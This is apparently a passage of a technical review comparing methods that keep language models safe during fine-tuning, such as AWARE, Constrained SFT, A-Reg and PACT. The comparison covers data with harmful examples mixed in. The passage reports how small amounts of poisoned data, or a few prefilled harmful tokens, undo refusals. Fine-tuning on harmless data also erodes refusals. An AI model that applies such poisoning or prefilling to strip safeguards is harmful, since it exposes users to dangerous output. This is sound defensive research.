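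*EFRame* (2025) describes the same problem in GRPO when the reward has several parts. If all the answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same main reward, so a minor part such as a brevity bonus determines the advantages. The model then learns to prefer short wrong answers. *EFRame* avoids this by using pass-or-fail rewards wherever possible. For a safety verifier, a pass mark of 0.5 would turn the bottom row into four zeros and keep the model from learning the wrong preference, but it would also discard real differences between a curt refusal and a helpful one.

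Increasing δ is a gentler fix. With δ = 0.1, the largest advantage in the bottom row drops from 1.41 to 0.37, while the largest in the top row drops only from 1.06 to 0.86. For prompts like this one, AWARE uses abstention relabelling, which replaces the policy-gradient update with SFT on a refusal.

Relabelling can also teach a refusal that the model never produces, because SFT can train on an answer that a developer supplies. The policy-gradient term cannot do this at any value of δ, because it depends entirely on differences among the model's own samples. Even a rare refusal is hard to reinforce this way. If the model refuses 1% of the time, four samples include at least one refusal in about 4% of cases, and twelve samples over three epochs do so in about 11%.

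The term is better suited to preserving behaviour that the model still has. If the model refuses 98% of the time, only about 8% of groups of four responses contain both a refusal and a scam message. This rises to 34% at a refusal rate of 90%, and to 84% at a rate of 60%. The correction therefore becomes more frequent as the model starts to refuse less often, at least on prompts in the training data.

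### What the normalisations distort

If δ is negligible, dividing by the standard deviation makes the mean of the squared advantages exactly 1 for every prompt whose scores differ at all. A prompt whose answers range from excellent to dangerous therefore counts as much as one whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point. The division also changes the meaning of the weight λ. In the constrained problem, λ was the penalty for one unit of misalignment, but after the division the effective penalty per unit depends on the spread of scores for each prompt.

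*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, recommends a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division. According to the guide, very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than prompts where half the answers succeed. With pass-or-fail scores, only the rarer outcome gets a larger advantage. In a group of one refusal and three scam messages, the refusal gets +1.73 and each scam message gets −0.58, while an even split gives +1 and −1.

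Removing the division still leaves prompts weighted unequally. *DisCO* (2025) shows that, for pass-or-fail rewards, Dr. GRPO weights each question by p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The same factor appears in the toy case, so it comes from the expected score itself and not from a flaw in the estimator. For a model that refuses a harmful prompt 1% of the time, the factor is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at 50%, so the signal is weak where the model behaves worst. Dividing by the standard deviation partly compensates by giving a rare refusal more weight, but it also amplifies the verifier's noise, so a larger δ looks preferable to either extreme. With one refusal scored 0.95 and three scam messages each scored 0.05, δ = 0.1 still gives the refusal an advantage of 1.38.

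The length normalisation is more contentious, because the literature on GRPO gives almost the opposite account of it from Bhatt and colleagues. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that dividing by the length of each answer causes a length bias, and suggests that this may partly explain why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, grew steadily longer during training. According to *RL in Name Only?* (2025), when two answers have the same advantage, each token of the shorter one gets a larger share. This favours brevity in good answers, but it favours length in bad ones, where the advantage is negative and a longer answer spreads the penalty over more tokens. An advantage of −1 works out at −0.02 per token for a 50-token scam message, but only −0.005 for a 200-token one.

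Each account identifies a real effect. With the sum, long answers have more total influence on the update. With the mean, all answers have about the same total influence, so each token in a short answer has more influence than each token in a long one. The derivation gives the sum, and dividing it by the same constant for every answer would keep the update's direction while making the numbers manageable. The per-token effect may matter more for a safety regulariser than for mathematics, because refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long. The mean would then push harder towards each token of a refusal than away from each token of a harmful answer. Plotting the lengths of good and bad answers separately during training would reveal this effect.

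### Earlier mixtures of likelihood and reward

Combining likelihood training with a score is an old idea. Around 2016, researchers in machine translation and summarisation had the same problem as AWARE's developers. They could not differentiate the scores they used to judge systems, such as BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. They also worried about exposure bias, where a model that sees only correct text in training never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

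Researchers tried several ways of combining likelihood training with a reward. MIXER, by Ranzato and colleagues, began with ordinary likelihood training and gradually used REINFORCE for more of the later words in each sentence. Reward-augmented maximum likelihood, by Norouzi and colleagues, kept the likelihood loss but trained on altered versions of the reference text, choosing better-scoring versions more often. It needed no samples from the model. Paulus and colleagues trained a summarisation model on a likelihood loss added to a reinforcement-learning loss. Bhatt and colleagues place AWARE in this tradition and note that the older methods typically used fixed weights and assumed the scores were reliable.

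Minimum risk training, another of these methods, samples a few translations, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 within the sample, and raises the average score under the rescaled probabilities. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that this common form of the method does not maximise the expected score. In their example, three outcomes score 1, 0 and 0.5, and a single parameter θ controls their probabilities. The best value is θ = 0.25, but the method settles at about 0.295 however long training runs.

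Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, used reinforcement learning to get the best results to date on a Chinese-English translation benchmark, but described such training as unstable. Choshen and colleagues asked whether such gains came from the reward at all. They fine-tuned a German-English system with REINFORCE, using expected BLEU as the reward, and the BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a constant reward of 1 for every output, which contains no information about quality, the score rose to 30.72.

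Their explanation is that REINFORCE mostly samples tokens that the model already considers likely, and a positive reward makes those tokens even more likely. The distribution becomes more peaked, which can improve translations without the model learning what makes a translation good. They measured this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. In simulations, the correct token became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps. In the real system, when the model got a token wrong, the correct token had started in fourth place or lower about half the time.

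The constant-reward result does not apply directly to an alignment term, because AWARE gives answers with equal scores an advantage of zero. Choshen and colleagues found that their system stopped learning when they centred the reward on zero, which made them more suspicious of the earlier gain. The finding about rank is more relevant. It agrees with the calculation for rare refusals and suggests that a policy-gradient term works best on a model that is already nearly right. Safety-trained chat models often meet this condition because refusals start at the top of their distribution.

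The experiment also suggests a control that AWARE's ablations lack. A verifier that gives random scores would be the equivalent of a constant reward. Dividing by s would still turn those scores into full-sized advantages, so the run would show how much of the improvement comes from noise, peaking or the other parts of the method. This would be worth one training run, given how little AWARE's results depended on the verifier's accuracy.

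### Single-stage training in reasoning models

Most recent work on mixing SFT with reinforcement learning concerns mathematics, where the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right. Researchers usually run SFT on worked solutions first, then reinforcement learning. Several methods now do both in a single stage, with a loss that closely resembles AWARE's.

*On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHORD, a method that minimises (1 − μ) L_GRPO + μ L_SFT. The SFT demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, whose style differs greatly from that of the model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SFT alone on these demonstrations first made the model worse at mathematics, then better than it was at the start, and finally slightly worse again as it overfitted.

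Fixing μ at 0.1 or 0.5 lowered performance, in some cases below that of reinforcement learning alone, and fixing it at 0.02 brought no significant improvement. Reducing μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps worked better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a fixed weight keeps pulling the model towards two different styles of reasoning, so it never settles into either.

The best results came from changing the weight of individual tokens. Each token of a demonstration gets the weight p(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability for it. Tokens with a probability near 1 therefore add little to the loss, and so do tokens with a probability near 0, which would otherwise disrupt the model most. With this weighting, a fixed μ of 0.1 was enough. Accuracy on AMC, a set of competition problems, was 62.5%, compared with 58.4% for the best two-stage run and 52.1% for reinforcement learning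 alone. Training on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was stable with token weighting but unstable with a simple combination of SFT and reinforcement learning.

This token weighting would protect a model that strongly tends to refuse, because such a model gives the first words of a harmful training answer a low probability. Its drawback as an alignment regulariser is that it would also slow the learning of a new house style, or of a refusal supplied by relabelling, if the model gives those words a low probability.

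*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights from entropy instead. The SFT weight is 0.5 × e^(−H), where H is the model's current entropy, so demonstrations count for less when the model is uncertain. The weight on the model's own correct answers is 0.1 × e^H, which rises with entropy. Entropy fell quickly under reinforcement learning alone, leaving the model less room to explore, but stayed steadier under the combined loss.

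Fixing the SFT weight at 1.0 lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 59.1% to 55.1%, and fixing the other weight at 1.0 lowered it to 56.2%. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence for adaptive weights. But the adaptive SFT weight cannot exceed 0.5, so fixing it at 1.0 at least doubled it. The comparison therefore changes the weight's size as well as whether it adapts, and a well-chosen constant might have done better.

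One of their side experiments more closely resembles fine-tuning a finished chat model. When they ran SFT after reinforcement learning, average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 37.4%, so later SFT can evidently undo skills as well as refusals.

The case for the single stage has since weakened. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traced several published gains to poor baselines. Software bugs had lowered the SFT scores that LUFFY and ReLIFT were compared with, and badly chosen training settings had lowered those for SRFT. With these problems corrected, the ordinary two-stage recipe averaged 57.0 on mathematics, compared with 53.2 for SRFT. SRFT still led on tests outside mathematics, by 62.5 to 59.9. A developer therefore has little reason to expect a single stage to improve task accuracy by itself, so the reason to add an alignment term during fine-tuning has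 to be that it prevents damage as it occurs.

Evidence from the gradients is mixed on how often the two objectives conflict. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports a conflict ratio between the SFT and GRPO gradients that stays near 0.5 throughout joint training, and interprets this as persistent conflict. But two unrelated gradients would also point in opposing directions about half the time, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. *CGL* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical interfaces, treats conflict as a cause of instability and removes it. When the angle between the two gradients exceeds 90 degrees, the method subtracts the part of the SFT gradient that opposes the GRPO gradient; otherwise it leaves the SFT gradient unchanged. For example, if the SFT gradient is (1, −1) and the GRPO gradient is (0, 1), the SFT gradient becomes (1, 0).

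In each of these experiments, the demonstrations and the reward both serve the task, so the two terms are not in direct opposition. With poisoned data, AWARE's SFT term trains the model to give a harmful answer while its alignment term pushes it towards refusal. Instability that appears when both terms serve the same goal is likely to be worse when they conflict.

### The number of samples and their cost

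Bhatt and colleagues tested how many answers per prompt (k) AWARE needs by training the 1B Llama model with four values of k. They used data from BioInstruct, a set of biomedical instructions, with 10% harmful examples.

| k | Harmful score, Alpaca | Task rating, Alpaca | Harmful score, BioInstruct | Task rating, BioInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.1% | 69.1 | 42.2% | 71.3 |
| 3 | 34.8% | 73.7 | 39.7% | 74.7 |
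| 4 | 33.7% | 75.2 | 37.3% | 75.1 |
| 6 | 33.5% | 75.0 | 37.1% | 75.2 |

Going from four answers to six made no difference beyond the variation between runs. Two answers were clearly too few and hurt both the task rating and safety. Bhatt and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates of the mean and spread. Another possible reason is that, with two answers, the advantage formula always gives +1 and −1 if the scores differ, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 0.9.

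They also describe AWARE as two to four times more sample-efficient than GRPO. They base this on the number of answers per prompt, four for AWARE and 8 to 16 for typical GRPO runs, not on measured time. But the same passage also gives GRPO's range as 4 to 16, and at four answers AWARE has no sample-efficiency advantage. No experiment varies GRPO's group size to find how many answers it needs to match AWARE.

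AWARE's update multiplies each answer's gradient by an advantage computed from the group's mean and standard deviation, just as GRPO's does. The paper's explanation for the difference is therefore also wrong, since it claims that AWARE uses group statistics only to adjust the strength of regularisation, while GRPO uses them to drive the gradient directly. Four answers may well be enough for this task, where most of the information is in whether the model refused, but the ablation supports this only for one small model.

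AWARE requires considerably more computation than plain SFT. Each training example requires four new answers, a verifier call that reads all of them, and a training pass over five answers instead of one. By the usual rule of thumb, reading a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. For a 1B model with a 12B verifier and answers of equal length, AWARE therefore needs roughly twenty times as much arithmetic as SFT, mostly for the verifier. If the trained model also had 12B parameters, the factor would be about eight. Actual times could differ a good deal, because generating text one token at a time uses hardware inefficiently. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge the overhead as a limitation but report no timings.

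The compute required also does not fall as the model improves. The gate may reduce the alignment term almost to zero on a well-behaved example, but only after the method has sampled and scored the answers.

The reported sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, is a problem for anyone trying to reproduce the method. At temperature 1 the model draws tokens with their actual probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Bhatt and colleagues state that they used a temperature of 0.0 "during response sampling for alignment estimation", to make the verifier's feedback deterministic and consistent. Taken literally, this would make all four answers to a prompt identical. A consistent verifier would then give them equal scores, so every advantage would be zero and the policy-gradient term would have no effect.

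The paper's results all but rule out this reading. Scores vary widely within a prompt in the plots, and k would hardly matter if all the samples were identical. The setting most likely applied to the verifier, which would fit the stated reason for it. In that case, the paper doesn't report the temperature used to sample the trained model's answers, and that temperature affects the outcome. The derivation assumes temperature 1. A lower value makes the samples more alike and leaves more prompts without a gradient, while a higher one produces more varied answers than users would normally see.

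## Holding the model near a safe reference with a KL penalty

A KL penalty needs only the probabilities that the trained model and the frozen reference give to the same text, whereas a policy-gradient term needs scores. There are two ways to measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and they penalise different changes.

### Forward and reverse KL

For two distributions p and q over the same set of answers, the KL divergence is

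KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)).

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. It averages the log ratio of their probabilities, weighted by the first distribution, so the order matters. KL(π ‖ π_ref), with the trained model first, is the reverse KL, and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the forward KL.

Suppose the reference refuses the grandmother's-password prompt 99% of the time and writes a scam message 1% of the time. If fine-tuning moves the model to an even split, the reverse KL is 1.61 and the forward KL is 0.64. For the harmless reminder about the bank appointment, suppose the reference opens half its messages with "Dear" and half with "Hi". If the model learns the new house style, which uses "Dear" 99% of the time, the reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61.

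Reverse KL is largest when the model starts doing something the reference rarely did, and forward KL is largest when the model stops doing something the reference often did. By this reasoning, reverse KL suits a safety regulariser better, since a developer worries about the model starting to write scam messages and usually doesn't mind if it stops using an old greeting.

Nobody can sum over all possible answers, but the KL between whole answers splits into a sum over tokens:

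KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[Σ KL(π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y_<t))].

The sum runs over positions t, and y_<t is the text before position t. Each term compares two next-token distributions, which software can do exactly. The equality holds only if the earlier text comes from the first distribution, here the trained model. SFT-based methods usually take it from the training answer instead, because the model has to process that answer anyway.

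With this shortcut, the penalty at the twentieth token of a harmful training answer compares how the two models continue nineteen tokens of harmful text, and the reference may not behave safely there. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B-Chat continue from the opening of a harmful answer. The model almost never complied without such an opening, but it gave harmful content in 42.1% of cases after five supplied tokens and in 57.0% after forty.

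### The best policy for a reward with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the developer usually subtracts a reverse KL penalty from the average score. Training then maximises

Σ π(y) u(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each π(y) equals the same constant c:

u(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β = c.

Solving for π(y) gives

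π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(u(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley pointed out in 2022 that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the exponential of the score as the evidence.

If there are only two possible answers, a refusal and a scam message, Z cancels. The best policy's odds of refusing are then the reference's odds multiplied by exp(difference in score / β). Suppose the reference refuses 60% of the time, a refusal scores 1 and a scam message scores 0. With β = 10, the best policy refuses 62% of the time, so the score has hardly any effect. It refuses 80% of the time with β = 1, 92% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1.

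With the KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative odds between any two answers that the verifier scores equally. Without it, the policy that maximises the score puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if that answer leads by only 0.01. AWARE's update has no KL term, so on the training prompts only its SFT term counteracts this concentration of probability.

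### The end point of SFT with a KL penalty

In ordinary fine-tuning the pull away from the reference comes from the training data. Let d(y) be the share of training examples for a prompt that have the answer y. SFT with a forward KL penalty minimises

−Σ d(y) log π(y) + β Σ π_ref(y) log(π_ref(y) / π(y)).

The part that depends on the trained model is −Σ (d(y) + β π_ref(y)) log π(y). A sum of this form is smallest when π is proportional to the factor in front of the logarithm, so

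π*(y) = (d(y) + β π_ref(y)) / (1 + β).

If the model can set the probabilities for each prompt separately, training makes it a weighted average of the data and the reference. Real models share weights between prompts and rarely train to the exact minimum, so the formula gives only the direction and rough size of the penalty's effect.

Suppose a dataset contains one scam message as the answer to the password prompt, and the reference gives that message a probability of 1%. The dataset also contains a correct answer to a task question, to which the reference gives 30%. With β = 9, training raises the probability of the scam message to (1 + 0.09)/10 = 10.9%, which many developers would accept. But it raises the probability of the correct answer to only (1 + 2.7)/10 = 37%, so the model has barely learned it.

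| KL weight β | Scam message, from 1% | Correct task answer, from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1/6 | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 65.0% |
| 9 | 10.9% | 37.0% |
| 24 | 5.0% | 32.8% |

No KL penalty weight in the table is satisfactory, because a weight low enough for the model to give the correct answer 90% of the time also lets it learn most of the scam message.

Reverse KL has no such simple solution here, but both cases are easy to solve numerically. With β = 9, the correct answer again ends at about 37%, while the scam message ends at 6.0% instead of 10.9%. The order of the two models in the KL divergence therefore matters in practice for rare harmful answers, but changing it doesn't remove the conflict.

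A developer can ease this trade-off by applying the penalty only to the tokens that matter most for safety, or by varying its weight with the risk of each example.

### Constrained SFT and the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues chose the tokens by position, reasoning that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Before any safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts in HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 study of harmless fine-tuning. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

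Fine-tuning quickly changes the model's predictions for the same tokens. Six gradient steps on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful score from 1.5% to 87.9%. Harmless data also raised the score. On Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, it reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suggest that the aligned model is very likely to open with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the training answers start directly with the summary. This mismatch produces very large updates to the predictions for the first tokens, which may also damage refusals.

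Their method, Constrained SFT, starts from the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token of the training answer:

r_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t).

The loss for one example is

−Σ (2/β_t) log σ(β_t log r_t), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Each position t has its own weight β_t. Qi and colleagues derive the loss from a token-level version of reward maximisation with a reverse KL penalty, but its effect is easier to see in the gradient. This is the ordinary SFT gradient with each token multiplied by

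w_t = 2 / (1 + r_t^β_t).

At the start the models are identical, so r_t = 1 and w_t = 1, and the update is plain SFT. As a training token becomes more likely than it was under the reference, w_t shrinks and learning at that position slows down. This slows learning most for tokens that were unlikely under the reference, because their probability can rise by a larger factor. If the probability of "Sure" at the start of an answer to a harmful prompt has risen from 1% to 10%, its weight is 0.02 with β_t = 2 and 0.89 with β_t = 0.1. A task token that has gone from 30% to 90% keeps a weight of 0.20 even at β_t = 2, because its probability has only tripled.

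Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.1 for the rest. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, because the constraint has no effect at r_t = 1 and a few large early steps could break the model's refusals before the constraint starts to work. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

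| Training | Harmful score after 100 harmful examples | Harmful score after Samsum | Accuracy after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| SFT | 88.9% | 23.4% | 41.7% |
| SFT with warm-up | 89.4% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| Constrained SFT without warm-up | 29.1% | 23.1% | 37.2% |
| Constrained SFT with warm-up | 4.6% | 3.2% | 37.4% |
| Same β_t everywhere, 0.1 | 86.2% | 3.9% | 39.4% |
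| Same β_t everywhere, 0.5 | 7.2% | 3.5% | 34.8% |
| Same β_t everywhere, 2 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

The constraint clearly works against harmful data, and setting it by position works better than using any single value. It reduced the gain from SFT on GSM8K by about four of sixteen points. The drop was small on two other tasks, from 51.7 to 50.1 for summarisation and from 99.1 to 98.5 for writing database queries. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT showed no measurable drop on GSM8K (63.6% against 63.3%).

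On harmless data, most of the safety benefit comes from the warm-up. Plain SFT with warm-up reduced the harmful score after fine-tuning on Samsum to 3.8%, while the constraint without warm-up left it at 23.1%. The paper's main comparison uses warm-up for Constrained SFT but not for plain SFT, so it overstates how much the constrained loss helps on harmless data. A developer with clean data should probably try warm-up before adding any regulariser.

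Blocked learning alone can't explain the 2.1% GSM8K score in the bottom row, because a model held exactly at the reference would still get 25.5%. Part of the reason may be that nothing in the loss pulls the model back to the reference. Every w_t is positive, so each update still makes the training answer more likely, only more slowly. Qi and colleagues prove that for very large β_t the loss is smallest at the reference, but the proof assumes that every token in the vocabulary can come next in the data, whereas a normal dataset has one answer per prompt.

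Other groups have reported widely varying results with constrained SFT. When Goel and colleagues used it to train five models on harmful data, the harmful scores were 4.3% to 14.0%. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K problems mixed with 10% harmful examples. The model scored 55.95% on the mathematics, slightly below its 56.56% before training and far below the 81.65% that plain SFT reached. It also gave harmful answers to 80% of the prompts in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues used LoRA and batches of two examples, whereas Qi and colleagues used batches of 64, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as much as their own. Even so, position weights that work in one setup evidently don't automatically work in another.

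### A-Reg: letting a risk score set the weight

Goel and colleagues keep the penalty on all tokens and let their critic's risk score s, between 0 and 1, set its weight. In this method, which they call adaptive regularisation or A-Reg, the loss for each step is

(1 − β) L_task + β L_KL, with β = 0.1 + 0.8s.

Because the two weights add up to 1, the end point for a forward KL is (1 − β) d(y) + β π_ref(y). At full risk, β is 0.9, nine times the weight on the task, and the scam message ends at 10.9% as before. At zero risk, β is 0.1, and the correct task answer ends at 0.9 + 0.03 = 93%. No fixed weight achieves both. These results depend on the critic's risk scores. If the critic mixed up the two examples, the scam message would end at 90% and the correct answer at 37%.

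Goel and colleagues describe the score as applying to an example or to a batch, and the choice matters if the data is mixed. They trained with batches of eight. If one example in a batch is harmful and the critic's scores are averaged, s is about 0.125 and β is only 0.2, which would let the scam message reach 80%. They also write the KL in two ways, with the trained model first in the main text and the reference first in the implementation appendix. Anyone reproducing the method should check both points in the code.

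The main experiment fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful question-answer pairs for 20 epochs. Plain SFT gave harmful scores of about 97%, while A-Reg gave 1.67% to 9.06%, close to the models' scores before fine-tuning. But the training data contained only harmful pairs, so the experiment could not measure any loss of performance on a useful task. A method that stopped the model from learning anything would have done equally well. The training pairs and test prompts also both came from HEx-PHI, so the penalty acted on much the same prompts as the test. On four other collections of harmful prompts, A-Reg's average harmful scores were between 1.5% and 10.5%, which shows that the protection generalises.

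The experiments on mixed data are more informative. Goel and colleagues added 1% to 9% harmful examples to Alpaca. Harmful scores were 63% to 95% under SFT and 1% to 9% under A-Reg. They measured task performance by having GPT-4 compare each model's answers with a reference answer and counting wins, and they describe SFT and A-Reg as performing similarly. A-Reg's win rate was below SFT's in 21 of 25 comparisons, by a modest two points on average. It was lower for four of the five models at the highest share of harmful data, so the figures don't support their claim that A-Reg brought slight improvements when more of the data was harmful. Constrained SFT lost about three points, which is also a modest drop.

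In this experiment, A-Reg's harmful score is exactly 4.00 points below that of Constrained SFT in 14 of 15 comparisons across three of the models. Separate training runs are very unlikely to produce such a regular gap, so these figures need an independent check before anyone relies on the comparison between the two methods.

GSM8K was meant to test whether A-Reg lets a model learn a demanding task. A-Reg beat plain SFT for all five models. However, SFT made four of the five worse at mathematics than they were before training, so any method that limits how much training changes the model will look good on those four. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 79.4% to 73.6% with SFT and to 77.2% with A-Reg. Only Qwen2.5-3B improved with SFT, from 64.7% to 66.6%, while A-Reg raised it to 70.2% and Constrained SFT to 72.9%.

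The harmful scores after GSM8K reveal a weakness in letting the training examples set the weight.

| Model | Before | A-Reg, harmful data | A-Reg, GSM8K | SFT, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 1.7% | 19.0% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 6.7% | 1.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 5.7% | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 9.1% | 13.3% | 14.0% |

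Under A-Reg, fine-tuning on school mathematics harmed three of the five models more than fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples did. This may follow from the formula for β. A critic that works properly gives mathematics problems a low risk score, so β stays near 0.1 and little keeps the model near the safe reference as its refusals erode. The Llama models held up well, so low risk scores don't always have this effect.

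Low risk scores may also explain the results of a test with "obedient agent" examples, which contain no harmful text either. A-Reg left Qwen2.5-7B with a harmful score of 16.0%, compared with 22.8% under SFT and 3.4% before training. It did much better on Llama-3.1-8B, with a score of 0.8% compared with 19.7% under SFT.

### Choosing the prompts for the penalty

The weakness arises partly because these methods measure the KL between the two models only on the training prompts, so the penalty's effect on other prompts depends on generalisation. This matters even more for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. A penalty on the coding prompts can slow the learning of the habit, but it doesn't directly constrain the answers to the unrelated questions, because neither model processes those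 questions during training.

Computing a KL penalty doesn't require a correct answer, so a developer can also measure it on prompts from outside the task, including harmful ones. SFT on answers written by the reference has the same effect, since it minimises an estimate of the forward KL on those prompts. Qi and colleagues used this in a separate experiment, where they taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful opening and mixed in ordinary Alpaca instructions answered by the original model. When answers were started with five harmful tokens, the share that were harmful fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

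### PACT: constraining only safety tokens

Wang and colleagues chose tokens by identity rather than position. Their method, PACT, requires the safety-trained model and the base model from before its instruction and safety training. It runs both on the safety-trained model's answers to harmful questions and measures how much more probability the safety-trained model gives each token in the vocabulary than the base model does. The 50 tokens with the largest average difference become the safety tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "provide" and the comma.

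To test whether these tokens affect safety, Wang and colleagues changed their scores in the base model as it generated answers. Making the 50 tokens more likely cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking them raised it to 41.5%. Doing the same to random tokens had almost no effect. The test did not measure whether promoting "I" and "cannot" at every step also made the model refuse harmless requests or write nonsense.

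During fine-tuning, PACT adds a forward KL penalty on the safety tokens with a weight of 3. It multiplies the reference's probability for each of those tokens by the token's average difference, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It doesn't do the same to the trained model's probabilities, so the penalty does more than hold the model near the reference. Suppose the reference splits its probability on safety tokens 60:40 between "I" and "but", and the average difference for "I" is three times that for "but". The target becomes 82:18, so even an unchanged model has to move towards "I". That may be why PACT sometimes leaves a model safer than it was before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B went from 9.5% on HarmBench before training to 0% afterwards, even with 10% harmful data.

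The published formula doesn't make clear whether PACT also rescales the trained model's probabilities to add up to 1 over the safety tokens. If it does, the penalty controls only the tokens' proportions. A model could then move 95% of its probability to "Sure" without any penalty, provided "I" and "but" kept the right ratio in what remained. However, Wang and colleagues found that the scores of safety tokens fell much less with PACT than with plain SFT, so in practice the method preserves the scores themselves to some extent.

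The last part of PACT addresses cases where the frozen reference model has to continue harmful text. At each position, the frozen model makes a second prediction from the answer so far, without the user's prompt. PACT mixes this with the normal prediction, giving the second prediction more weight when the trained model spreads its probability over many safety tokens, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of harmful context. This weight decreases later in the answer.

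They tested the parts by adding them one at a time, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic, again with 10% harmful data.

| Penalty | Task accuracy | Harmful score, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| KL on the full vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Only safety tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| Plus token weights | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| Plus prediction without the prompt | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| Plus fading over the answer | 89.1% | 13.5% |

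Restricting the penalty to safety tokens, the idea in the paper's title, accounts for four points of the improvement. Computing the reference model's prediction without the prompt accounts for 41. The reference model's input therefore mattered far more than the number of tokens the penalty covered. The full-vocabulary penalty also had the highest accuracy, so this experiment shows no sign that it prevented the model from learning the task. However, news sorting is easy, and the model already scored 83.2% before training.

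On GSM8K, a harder test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 80.9% with PACT and 81.7% with plain SFT. Its harmful score on HarmBench was 29.5% with PACT and 94.5% with plain SFT. PACT combined task performance and safety far better than Constrained SFT did in the same setup, but its protection was incomplete, since the model's harmful score was 7.0% before fine-tuning.

### When the reference is unsafe

A KL penalty preserves the reference model's faults as well as its strengths. Llama-2-7B-Chat continues a harmful opening 42.1% of the time, and a penalty that kept a fine-tuned model identical to it would preserve that weakness. The developer would have to fix the reference first, as Qi and colleagues did with their recovery examples.

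A reward can correct such faults if the KL penalty is weak enough. Suppose the reference refuses the password prompt 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a scam message. The best policy then refuses 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1, but 2.7% with β = 1. Sampling would also rarely produce a refusal to reinforce, so AWARE would have to rely on relabelling at first.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that AWARE has an advantage over Constrained SFT, which they call DPO-C, because it needs only a verifier rather than a safety-trained reference. They report that AWARE can correct a model that was unsafe before fine-tuning began. The principle is sound, but how much we can conclude from a direct comparison depends on which reference Constrained SFT is given.

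If Constrained SFT uses the unsafe starting model as its reference, it has no information about safe behaviour and is certain to fail. A separate safe reference would stop the model from getting worse but would not bring the refusals back. On a harmful training answer, the unsafe model already gives the tokens far more probability than the safe reference does, so w_t is close to zero and the model barely changes.

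An ordinary KL penalty would be a stronger alternative to AWARE. Its end point, (d(y) + β π_ref(y)) / (1 + β), does not depend on the starting model, so with a safe reference and harmful prompts in the data it would pull an unsafe model back towards refusing. A developer who has a safe version of the same model could also start fine-tuning from it. AWARE works without a safe reference, which is most useful when no safe version exists, as with a base model that has never had safety training, or when no available model has the desired property yet, such as following a bank's own rules on investment advice.

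## Setting the weight between the task and the alignment term

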